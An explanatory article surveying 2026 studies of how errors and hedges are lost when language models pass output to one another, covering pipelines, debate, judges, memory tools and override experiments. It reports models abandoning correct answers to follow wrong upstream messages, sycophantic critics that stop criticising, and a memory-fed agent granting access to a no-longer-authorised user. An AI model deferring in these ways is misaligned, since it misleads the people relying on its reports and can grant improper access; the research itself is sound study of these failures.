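# How confident claims become unquestioned premises when language models read each other's output

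## Language models that read each other's output

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Many systems now connect several models, so that one model's output becomes part of another's input. For example, one model might extract figures from a company's accounts, a second might do calculations with them, and a third might write the report. Developers do this to split up a long job, run the parts in parallel, and give each model its own instructions.

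When language models read each other's output, mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. If the first model guesses a figure and doesn't say it is a guess, later models may use it in calculations, explain it and base recommendations on it. The figure has then become a premise, a claim that later reasoning depends on, although nobody established that it was correct.

### What a model receives

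In a model call, a program sends a request containing text and the model returns text. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request as "independent and stateless", which means that the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat feels continuous because the program resends the earlier messages with each new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, adds that the earlier replies in this history need not have come from Claude and that a developer can write them. So when a model receives a passage marked as its own previous answer, it has little besides the mark and the writing style to judge whether it wrote the passage.

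The text also mostly leaves out how a claim was produced. An upstream model (the one whose call produces a message) may have copied a number from a document, worked it out, or filled a gap with something likely. Each of these can produce the same sentence, and the downstream model usually receives only the sentence. One partial exception is that OpenAI lets an application carry a model's reasoning from earlier turns into later ones within a conversation.

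Less information usually passes between separate models at the handoff, the point where one call's output goes to the next. Anthropic documents how a main Claude model can start "subagents" to do parts of a job (an agent is a model set up to pursue a task, often with tools such as search). Normally the main model gives a subagent only a written prompt and gets back only its final message. The subagent may have gone through dozens of files, but the main model receives a short summary, which it may well summarise again for the user. A "fork" starts with a copy of the whole conversation, but the main model doesn't receive its intermediate work either. Anthropic's software scans the returning message for text that imitates system commands, but this security measure doesn't check whether the summary is true.

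OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide says that each message between its agents contains a message type, a task name, a sender and a payload of text. An agent can put its evidence or doubts in the payload, but neither has a separate field. OpenAI also adds a standing instruction to each agent's prompt that describes all agents in the team as "equally intelligent and capable". This describes the sender's general ability but gives no information about the particular claim.

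### Pipelines, debates, judges and memories

A pipeline is a fixed sequence of model calls in which each call works on the previous one's output. The shortest useful version has two steps, a draft and a review. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, partly because an automated design search had selected the same two steps for several benchmarks. Longer pipelines differ in how much of the earlier output each model receives. In the pipeline Singh and Pawar built for *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), each model receives only the previous model's text. In the sequential systems Chun and Ahmed examined in *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026), each model receives every earlier reply, so a later model could detect that a number had changed.

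Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of debate, so they wrote their own. It requires two or more agents that discuss the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. It excludes one-way feedback, a single model reflecting on its own work, and agents that do separate subtasks and pass the results along. The last exclusion matters most here because debaters typically all have the question and can attempt it alone, whereas a model late in a pipeline may depend on earlier models for the information it works from. A debate can end in agreement, a vote or a ruling by another model. Other layouts in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) include a hub, where one model sees all the workers' answers before writing its own, and a tree, where each model combines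 the answers of the two below it.

The content of the models' messages depends a good deal on how the models are arranged. Chun and Ahmed collected 41,330 records of exchanges and had a model label the contents of every reply, after checking its labels against human ones. In their simplest sequential system, more than 92% of replies contained reasoning, but at most 1.2% contained any verification, which they define as tracing back through an answer to see whether it holds. In debates, roughly 30 to 44% of replies contained verification. All their agents ran on older open models from the Qwen2.5 family, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems, but the gap between the two arrangements is large, and both used the same models.

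A judge is a model that scores other models' work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it receives the original prompt, one or more responses and a set of criteria, and either gives a score or picks the better of two responses. Sometimes it also gets a reference answer, which is particularly useful for factual questions the judge may not be able to answer from its own knowledge. Without one, a judge can easily grade how convincing an answer looks instead of whether it is correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. That is a good result for matching preferences, but it doesn't show that the judges can identify correct answers, because people can prefer wrong ones too.

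When a model has a memory, the two calls may be days apart. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude save files in a directory, and the company's software adds an instruction to check that directory before doing anything else. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a similar practice in Claude Code, its programming agent, where each session starts afresh but Claude's earlier notes carry over. Other products have a model condense conversations into short "facts" and store those. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports that one of them, mem0, turned the remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion into the record "Alice's clearance is admin". Even when the same model writes a note and later reads it, once the conversation is gone it has no better access to the basis for the note than any other reader would.

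### A cost figure passes through four models

Singh and Pawar illustrate the whole process with a financial report on Boeing. Their pipeline has a Researcher that extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst that computes changes and ratios, a Writer that turns these into prose, and a Reviewer. Only the Researcher works from the filings.

Boeing's cost of goods sold, roughly what it spent to produce what it sold, was $63.1 billion. The Researcher's output gives $71.2 billion. At this stage, anyone with the filing could easily find the error by comparing the two numbers.

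The Analyst then reports that costs rose 8.3% on the year before. Its arithmetic may be faultless, but the filing has no line to check "8.3%" against, so to find the error someone would have to work out which two numbers went into the calculation and look up both. The error also turns a fall in costs into a rise. The example's numbers imply that the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so the true figure of $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4%.

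The Writer uses this to write about "significant cost headwinds", with costs up 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruptions. The Writer added the supply chain explanation, which sounds like something an analyst would know, but the pipeline itself created the rise it explains. The Reviewer, which has no source documents and can only check the report for internal consistency, approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

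The Reviewer's verdict is defensible given the material it had. The total, the percentage and the story agree with one another because all three derive from the same wrong number. A more suspicious reader would also have found little to object to, because a cost figure 12.8% too high is well within the plausible range for a company of that size. When Singh and Pawar planted similar errors in test runs, a model acting as auditor caught fewer of them at each later step.

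### When a model has adopted a claim

To measure how far an error has spread, a researcher needs a rule for when a later model has adopted it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single false claim and defines two ways a model can adopt it. In direct entailment, the model's output logically implies the claim, most obviously by repeating it. In implicit reliance, the output contains a conclusion or an action that would no longer stand if the claim were removed from the model's input or reversed there. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count as adoption.

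One example is the claim that Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion. The Writer's sentence repeats it, which is direct entailment. The Analyst's "costs rose 8.3%" is implicit reliance, because with the true figure in the input, both the percentage and the word "rose" would be wrong. The Reviewer's approval mentions no figure, but it also depends on the claim. If the report had said $63.1 billion, the total would have contradicted the growth rate, and a consistency check should have failed.

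A search of the outputs for "$71.2 billion" would therefore find the figure in the Writer's text but miss the Analyst's percentage and the Reviewer's approval. If the Reviewer had written that the $71.2 billion figure looked doubtful and should be removed, the search would have counted that rejection as a case of the error spreading. The search can also miss plain repetition, as when one model writes "$71.2B" and another writes "71200" in a column of millions.

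Implicit reliance is harder to measure because it depends on what the downstream model would have answered if the upstream message had been different. The direct method is to run the model again with the message changed. Gong and colleagues hold the task and the evidence fixed, and compare the answers when the message is hidden, shown as written, or altered to reach the opposite conclusion. The hidden-message run also helps check whether the model might have reached a false claim without the message. Xie and colleagues' definition would still count that as adoption, because the model's output entails the claim, even if the message did not cause it.

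### Doubt, weight and the chance to check

Singh and Pawar write of pipelines like theirs, "Every agent trusts its predecessor completely." The word "trust" here covers several things that can vary independently, and experiments that measure one of them are often cited as evidence about another.

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may", "suggests" or "probably". A model that rewrites a message can drop the hedge and keep the claim, and readers of the new version can't tell that the claim was ever hedged. Losing a hedge is different from losing a source, and Kwon tests the two separately. "Alice is *probably* an admin" has a hedge but no source, while a flat statement attributed to "a user" has a source but no hedge. No hedge was lost in the Boeing example, because the Researcher stated the figure without one.

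Most of the psychological-sounding terms in this literature describe how much weight the downstream model gives the message. Sycophancy first meant that a model gives up a correct answer to suit its user. Between models, it means that one agrees with another at the expense of accuracy or its assigned role, as when a critic stops criticising. Conformity means that a model moves towards the answer others have given, which does harm only when that answer is wrong. Self-preference bias means that a model tends to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes later research that ties this bias to how familiar a text is to the judge, as well as to which family of models wrote it.

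It also matters whether the downstream model could have checked the claim. That depends partly on provenance, the record of where a claim came from, what supports it and whether anyone verified it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a stored note that a user lives in Seattle. The note reads the same whether the user said so or a third party reported it without the user ever confirming it. Even if the note is true, a model reading it has no basis for deciding whether it may act on the note, for instance by updating the user's profile. Provenance only points to the evidence, so a label tracing the $71.2 billion to a particular filing would have helped the Reviewer only if the Reviewer could open the filing.

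That is why the Boeing example is weaker evidence about trust than it looks. The Analyst had no other source for the figure, so it could hardly have shown scepticism except by refusing the job, and we would expect the Reviewer to approve whether it was trusting or wary. Gong and colleagues' experiments are much more informative about trust, because their downstream models had the evidence for the right answer and in some cases still gave up that answer for the upstream model's wrong one.

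## How hedges and doubts disappear between steps

A downstream model can only respond to doubts that appear in the text it receives. Many claims start with a hedge that disappears when a model rewrites, shortens or stores the text, and other doubts are never written down.

### Rewriting a single sentence

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied rewrites that were supposed to keep the original meaning. In one example, a radiology report mentions extra empty space behind the breastbone and gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation. When Qwen3 (8B), a small open model, paraphrased the sentence, it gave COPD as the cause. Both versions name the same finding and disease, so a check for invented facts could easily miss the change, but a doctor relying on the paraphrase might start treating COPD too soon.

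Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. When a model rewrites a text, the certainty difference is c(rewrite) − c(original). Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which this difference is not zero. It has an upward part, the share of rewrites that sound more certain than the original, and a downward part, the share that sound less certain. The measure ignores the size of the shift and whether the claim is true, so a rewrite that turns a correct guess into a flat statement still counts as distortion.

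Scoring each text separately gave fairly certain and very certain sentences almost the same score, so the researchers had a model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly. The texts were labeled A and B, with nothing to show which was the original, and the model picked one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts agreed on the direction but not the strength, the researchers used the milder one. If the verdicts pointed in opposite directions, they reported the pair separately as inconsistent.

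They then gave 240 of the pairs to 129 human raters, who agreed with one another only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge's answers correlated better with the average human rating than a typical rater's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human rater.

An earlier trial with a slightly different prompt gives a rough idea of the judge's errors. The judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. But among 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it reported 13 shifts, nine of them upward. Some of the measured distortion is therefore probably noise, which may be biased slightly upward.

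The main test used 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them selected because they sounded uncertain. Five models paraphrased the scientific sentences and also rewrote them as a New York Times journalist might. They paraphrased the radiology sentences too, and put them into plain language for patients. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of distorted outputs ranged from 30.0% for gpt-5-nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3 (70B). The highest rate on any one task was 75.3%, for Gemini 3.1 (fl) rewriting scientific sentences as news. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that sounded more certain or less certain than the original, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

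| Model | Science, more certain | Science, less certain | Radiology, more certain | Radiology, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 19.0 | 21.9 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 (H) | 37.5 | 24.2 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 (fl) | 42.9 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 33.4 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 33.5 | 33.1 | 12.3 | 19.9 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But Llama and gpt-5-nano raised and lowered it about equally often on science, and on radiology Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

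These averages also depend on the mix of sentences, since a sentence that already sounds certain has little room to become more so. Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the originals with the most certain quarter. In science, every model except Llama raised certainty in 50 to 75% of the least certain sentences, but lowered it in only 10 to 35% of the most certain ones. The increases are the more worrying change for a pipeline, because later readers most need the hedges in the least certain sentences.

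Most of the shifts were small. When the researchers counted only outputs judged "clearly" more certain or less certain, the distortion rate in news writing fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%, although four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. So a single rewrite often strengthens the wording a little but only occasionally presents a guess as fact.

### Why certainty rises

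The models are probably imitating a genre, which would explain part of the effect in news writing. Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases like "Researchers have discovered", which replace a cautious verb with a triumphant one. Human journalists do this too, but the same judge found distortion in only 23.9% of the human-written news versions of these findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists had different instructions and may have known more about the research.

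Shortening also contributes, since hedges are easy to cut. But several models raised certainty in roughly 45 to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length, so shortening can't be the only cause.

The researchers suggest that distortion is higher in science than in radiology because models saw similar scientific claims in training and fall back on familiar phrasing. The difference may also come from the prompts. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original, which pushes them to replace words like "may", while the radiology prompt had no such instruction. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but a pipeline that allows copying might distort scientific claims less than the models did in these tests.

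Random word choice doesn't explain the distortion, which did not fall when the randomness was turned off. Models usually pick each word partly at random, in proportion to its estimated probability. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely word, distortion rose by 9 to 20%, mostly through more upward shifts. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the paper's introduction describes the effect of temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, as insignificant for most models.

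In some model families, larger models distorted certainty less often. Distortion in news writing fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the table, to 55.7% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did no better than the smallest model in its family, but only 15.1% of its rewrites sounded more certain than the original, while 31.0% sounded less certain. Inflating certainty is therefore a common tendency among these models, but not a universal one.

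Instructions reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The researchers added three, one after another, telling the models to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three in place, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% in scientific paraphrase and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news. The first two instructions didn't change the models' tendency to raise certainty more than they lowered it. Only the third brought upward and downward shifts roughly into balance.

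### Five rewrites in a row

Pipelines rewrite text more than once, so Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. In science, most of the shift came at the first pass and the rates then levelled off, but in radiology they kept climbing. Claude 4.5 (H) had raised certainty in 20% of examples after one pass and in 40% after five. The share of examples that sounded less certain barely changed, and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama.

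In one of these chains, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became effusions that "may be present" and then effusions that "are present". In another, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" ended up as infiltration "evidenced by" the scan. The change from "could be" to "may be" is so slight that a check comparing each version only with the previous one might well accept it, so catching the whole drift requires a comparison with the original.

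One possible reason for the difference between the fields is that the radiology sentences started with more hedging, at 4.84 hedging words per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. The researchers describe this pattern but don't claim that it caused the difference.

Normal handoffs usually carry longer texts than the single sentences paraphrased in these chains. When the models paraphrased or summarised whole scientific abstracts, 15.0 to 24.8% of claims changed in certainty, far fewer than with single sentences. But the changes were more lopsided, with upward shifts outnumbering downward ones by about three to one for gpt-5-nano and eleven to one for Claude. For whole radiology findings sections, the rates of change were only 2 to 5%. These tests are closer to what pipelines do, but their results are less secure than the rest of the study because human raters have not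 yet validated the version of the judge that produced them.

### Summaries and memory notes

Handoffs often have a length limit as well. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 workplace scenarios, such as scheduling and customer support, in which one model summarises a conversation for the next. The conversations contained facts that the next model needed and short phrases that limited how it should use them. Some were hedges like "probably" and "not confirmed", and others were privacy restrictions like "for the coordinator only". A judge model scored each phrase 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out.

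The average score for keeping limiting phrases was about 0.80 for summaries without a length limit and about 0.57 for summaries of at most 25 words, while the facts survived almost completely in both. The score combines hedges with privacy restrictions, which were the study's main subject, so it doesn't show how many hedges disappear. The same pattern is plausible for hedges, though, because a model limited to 25 words would probably keep a meeting time and drop "not confirmed". How well a summary kept the facts was also almost unrelated to how well it kept the limiting phrases, so checking its facts wouldn't reveal the loss.

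Kwon tested two memory products that store conversations as short facts, mem0 and LangMem, and found that both rewrote hedged remarks as flat statements every time, whereas a simple store that kept remarks word for word never did. In one test, a conversation mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator. She later lost that status in a session that was not given to the memory products. Both kept a confident record that she was an administrator, with no sign that it might be out of date, and an agent relying on the record granted 11 of 16 access requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated the record and the agent granted none.

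Kwon also tested the effect of wording by putting different versions of the false claim directly into the prompt. All five models tested granted 81% of requests when the prompt stated flatly that Alice had administrator clearance. With "probably" added, two Claude models granted none and the other three granted between 24 and 40%. Some other hedges had much less effect, and most models treated "reportedly" like a plain statement. These are small, constructed scenarios, and the rates depend on which requests Kwon included. Still, the results suggest that the later models would often have been more careful if the memory had kept the original wording.

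Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summaries and memory notes often drop the label marking a claim as unverified, and that later readers then accept the claim more often.

### Choices that hide how close they were

In all these cases, a later step removed a hedge that had been written down. A model can also be unsure and leave no sign of it. Suppose an agent has to look up a company's annual revenue and can search by calendar year or by financial year. It might give the two searches probabilities of 51% and 49%, or of 99% and 1%. If it always picks the more likely search, it sends the same tool call in both cases. The search engine, and any model that sees only the call, can't tell a near coin toss from a clear preference.

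Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that most handoffs lose the upstream model's uncertainty. They represent that model's state as a probability distribution π over the outputs it might send, and the handoff as a rule Φ that picks one of them. Two different distributions can give the same output, so that Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂), and a downstream model that sees only the output must then estimate the same risk for both. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is almost exactly 1 bit for a 51-to-49 choice and about 0.08 bits for a 99-to-1 choice. After the handoff it is zero in both cases, because the message contains a single choice.

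A complete tool call or a neatly filled-in form looks ready to use, so a downstream model may assume the content is reliable. This effect has been called confidence laundering.

The mathematical point is correct, but it applies only to a reader who sees nothing but the output. A downstream model that also has the question and the company's accounts might notice that there are two kinds of year to choose from. The upstream model's probabilities may also be wrong. If it prefers the wrong search by 99 to 1, passing that number on would make the mistake look safer.

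Shi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's uncertainty can be recovered after a handoff. They gave Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, a web search tool and questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. For each question, they sampled 20 answers and grouped them by meaning. If the answers fell into many groups, they labelled the model as highly uncertain on that question. They then tested how well a predictor could recover this label from four kinds of handoff. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-uncertainty case above a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

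With the answer alone, the score was 0.618. A numerical uncertainty score raised it to 0.667, and a description of the uncertainty in words raised it to 0.785. The best result, 0.874, came from an unusual kind of message: some of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The accuracy figures are less impressive. The handoff with a verbal description was 79.2% accurate, but always guessing "uncertain" might do as well. In a related analysis, the researchers classed about 79% of the questions as highly uncertain, so that guess would be about as accurate if the same cut-off applied here.

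This experiment supports the claim that a bare answer gives little information about how unsure the model was. It doesn't measure whether a downstream model makes better decisions when it gets the extra information. On a closely related question, a chart in the paper shows that an uncertainty signal reduced downstream overconfidence in every model tested, but the text gives no figures for the size of the reduction. The larger claim, that lost uncertainty makes errors grow through whole systems, is argued but not measured.

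Describing doubt in words also helps only if the words match the doubt. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, examined this in 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the confidence of the sentences that contained it. This test is lenient because a model that uses "perhaps" quite differently from people can still pass if it does so consistently.

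Within one dataset, these averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges also tended to stand for similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. Without those, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So even if every later step copies "likely" faithfully, the word may not reliably show that the first model was more confident than if it had written "possibly". The presence or absence of a hedge seems to be a steadier signal, and it is lost when a rewrite drops the hedge.

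### Passing a claim through a tool

A claim can also appear to gain support without any change in its wording. Agents often call tools such as databases or calculators, and the software adds the output to the conversation, labeled as a tool result. Sometimes the tool is another language model with a name like "risk expert". When an agent queries it about a task and it returns "High risk", the software gives this opinion the same label as a database record.

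Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, call this semantic laundering: a weakly supported statement gains the status of an observation by passing through a trusted interface, even though no step added a new observation or a validated rule of inference. They propose that systems distinguish tools that observe the world, such as sensors and databases, from tools that compute results from existing observations and tools that generate new statements, such as language models. Generated statements would never count as observations. Computed results need some care too, because a calculator given the wrong Boeing cost figure would have returned the same 8.3% rise as the Analyst.

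This is a position paper without experiments. Its main theorem is that models will end up vouching for one another's claims if a system accepts every tool result as an observation and lets statements written by models affect how firmly it asserts other statements. The conclusion follows almost directly from these two assumptions, so the practical question is how many systems satisfy them. Romanchuk and Bondar argue from typical code that common agent frameworks do. Experiments are still needed to find out whether models believe a claim more when it comes back as a tool result.

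They are right that the label "tool result" adds no support by itself, but their further claim that even an ideal second model adds none, because it observes nothing new, seems too strong. In one of their examples, a model diagnoses pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. Suppose the diagnosis really has a 65% chance of being right, and a second model approves 90% of correct diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, its approval raises the chance to about 85%, with no new test on the patient. If the second model approved correct and wrong diagnoses equally often, the chance would stay at 65%.

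## When an upstream message replaces a correct answer

A second model's check is useful only if that model can keep a correct answer when the first model's message is wrong. Gong and colleagues tested this in a single handoff.

### Why a free message shouldn't hurt

Decision theory suggests that an extra message should do no harm on average. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person can't expect to do worse by looking at free information before deciding. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate this with a bet on a horse and a free tip.

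Suppose a bettor can win or lose $1 on a horse and thinks it has a 45% chance of winning. The best choice is not to bet, which gains nothing. Now suppose a tipster predicts a win half the time, and the bettor expects the horse to win in 70% of those cases and 20% of the others. Betting only when the tipster predicts a win gains an average of 20 cents per race. If the tips were worthless, the bettor could ignore them and again gain nothing.

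Even a good tipster is sometimes wrong, so the theorem doesn't imply that every tip helps. It also assumes that the bettor weighs the tips properly. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work showing that the theorem can fail for people who take a signal at face value. If only 40% of the tipster's picks won, someone who followed every pick would lose an average of 20 cents per bet.

A downstream model can ignore an upstream message. Even if it uses messages sensibly, it will occasionally replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But if it does worse on average with messages than without them, it is using them badly, most likely by giving them too much weight.

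### Measuring the value of a message

In Gong and colleagues' draft-and-review pipeline, the upstream model passed its reasoning and answer to the downstream model. The researchers varied whether the downstream model had its own evidence and whether it saw the upstream message. To hide the message, they replaced it with a placeholder such as "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

The questions came from five benchmarks. In BIRD, the task is to write a database query, and the evidence is a description of the database. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA require combining several facts, and DROP tests reasoning about a single passage. The main upstream model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Its error rate ranged from 13% on 2WikiMultihopQA to 61% on BIRD.

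The value of a message, τ, is the downstream model's accuracy with the message shown minus its accuracy with the message hidden. The researchers calculate τ separately with and without evidence. The interaction, Γ, is the difference between the two:

Γ = τ(without evidence) − τ(with evidence)

A positive Γ means a message is less useful to a model that has its own evidence. The table shows results, in percent, for GPT-4o-mini as the downstream model on HotpotQA. The scoring gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

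| | Message shown | Message hidden | Value of message (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | 67.4 | 33.1 | +34.3 |
| With evidence | 67.2 | 72.9 | −5.7 |

Here Γ is 34.3 − (−5.7) = 40.0 points. It was positive in all 25 combinations of five downstream models and five benchmarks, ranging from 16.9 to 69.2. Any message is less useful to a model that already has the answer, so a positive Γ alone doesn't show that anything went wrong.

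The first column of the table shows that once GPT-4o-mini had the message, adding the evidence made almost no difference to its accuracy. The same was true on the other three question-answering benchmarks, where the evidence changed its score by less than two points. BIRD was the only benchmark where the evidence still helped noticeably, by about nine points.

### How often models gave up correct answers

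The researchers gave each model the evidence three times without a message and counted a question as one it could answer alone if it was correct at least twice. Across all 25 combinations, 2,667 items met this test. When the message was present, the downstream models got 297 of them (11.1%) wrong, and the researchers call these items overridden. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate on BIRD, where it got 24 of 75 items (32%) wrong even though the prompt included a warning that the draft might be wrong and an instruction to correct it if needed.

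The 11.1% includes many items where the upstream answer was right, so the risk from a wrong message is higher than 11.1%. In the 21 combinations where the researchers could check each upstream answer, 250 of the 279 overrides followed a wrong upstream answer. The other 29 probably reflect chance variation or misreading.

The downstream models usually made the same mistake as the upstream model. In an audit of 82 overrides from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, 77 of the final answers matched the wrong answer in the message. If the messages had merely confused the models, we would expect a wider range of errors.

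However, a model that copies a wrong answer might also have answered wrongly on its own. GPT-4o-mini copied the upstream error on 61 of the 100 HotpotQA questions where the upstream answer was wrong, but it couldn't have answered 38 of those 61 correctly alone.

Messages also rescued 202 of the 966 items that models failed alone, and overrode correct answers on 274 of the 2,184 they could solve, summed across models on the four benchmarks other than DROP. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), where several peers gave answers without reasons, wrong peers did much more harm than correct peers did good.

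With evidence present, help and harm nearly cancelled out in Gong and colleagues' experiments. The mean τ was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to +3.3. This average hides large differences between models, as the values of τ with evidence show:

| Downstream model | BIRD | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.3 | −5.7 | +7.7 | +21.8 | +23.2 |
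| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −4.0 | −5.2 | +10.5 | +16.8 | +20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −12.0 | −5.8 | −10.2 | −7.1 | +7.5 |
| GLM-5 | −12.7 | −3.4 | −5.9 | −7.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −4.7 | −6.3 | −5.4 | −6.1 | −1.7 |

The bottom three models could solve more questions alone, so GPT-4o-mini's messages could help them on fewer questions and hurt them on more. They did worse with the messages on every benchmark except DROP. These losses suggest that a model can't always ignore a bad message, and that asking a strong model to review a weak model's draft can be worse than giving the strong model only the question.

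### Was it the message's conclusion?

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the downstream models were following the message's conclusion by having another model rewrite messages to reach the opposite conclusion, while keeping the format and much of the evidence. On HotpotQA questions where the upstream answer was right, accuracy fell from 96.0% with the original message to 57.0% with the rewritten one, compared with 90.8% without any message. Where the upstream answer was wrong, correcting it raised accuracy from 37.0% to 66.7%. Accuracy moved in the same directions in all 11 combinations tested.

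Those rewrites also changed some of the reasoning. In a stricter test, the researchers took correct messages and changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating the conclusion. On MuSiQue questions that the downstream models had answered correctly alone, GPT-4o-mini lost 12 of 48 correct answers after reading the edited messages, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 13 of 51, and Kimi K2.6 lost three of 49. Effects on HotpotQA were smaller, and on BIRD the three models together lost one answer out of 113.

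So a wrong conclusion can change an answer even when the reasoning before it supports a different one. The BIRD result is surprising because BIRD had the highest override rates in the main experiment. Perhaps a wrong database query is persuasive mainly when the reasoning in the message supports it.

### A second look, the order and the label

Models often change their answers when asked to reconsider, even with nothing new to read. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, took multiple-choice questions on which five GPT-4o agents had disagreed and asked each agent to answer again. Without any message from the others, 37% of the answers changed. The model found these questions difficult, so the rate would probably be lower on a more typical set. Still, a fair test of a message's effect needs to compare answers given after reading it with second attempts made without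 it.

Gong and colleagues therefore had the downstream model do the same two-step review with and without the upstream message. Among HotpotQA questions with a wrong upstream answer, GPT-4o-mini got 34 right only when the message was hidden and five right only when it was shown. The counts were nine and zero for DeepSeek-V3.2 and four and zero for Kimi K2.6, though Kimi's are too small to be conclusive. Because both conditions included a second look, that alone can't explain the difference.

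The downstream model still replaced correct answers with wrong ones when it answered from the evidence before seeing the message, so the order of the information doesn't explain the effect either. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that replaying the model's full correct reasoning before wrong advice did protect its answer, although advice with a false explanation still did much more damage than a bare wrong note. The results may differ because Gong and colleagues' models usually gave a short first answer without writing out their reasoning.

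Replaying the model's full reasoning protects a correct first answer, but it also makes a wrong one harder to correct. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, a short note with the right answer led to a correct final answer in 23.3% of cases when the model's full wrong reasoning came before it, compared with 43.9% when only the wrong conclusion did.

Deference to a "teammate" doesn't seem to explain GPT-4o-mini's errors on HotpotQA. Gong and colleagues tested it on 64 questions it could answer alone, showing it the same wrong messages under different labels. It missed 17 questions when the messages were labelled as a teammate's draft, 16 when they were labelled as the output of an unverified tool, and 18 when no source was given, compared with one when the message was hidden. It still missed 16 when told that the evidence took precedence over the teammate's draft. The other two models tested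 also showed no significant differences between labels, but Kimi K2.6 made so few errors that the test could easily have missed a difference. The MuSiQue samples were too small to show whether the label matters there.

### Citing the right evidence and following the message

Asking models to reason step by step did not produce a statistically significant change in the override rate on HotpotQA for any of the four models. The rate changed by no more than two points for three of them and rose from 15% to 32% for GPT-5.4. On MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6's rate fell from 91% to 45%, but that comparison covers only 11 questions.

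Step-by-step reasoning worked much better against errors that the researchers had inserted. On HotpotQA it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's override rate from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. Mistakes that models make naturally may be harder to spot because they come with plausible reasoning. Experiments with planted errors could therefore make this defence look stronger than it is.

Gong and colleagues had two people read 60 responses in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.6 reasoned step by step and still gave up a correct answer. Nearly all of the responses cited relevant evidence, and the readers agreed on 59 of the 60.

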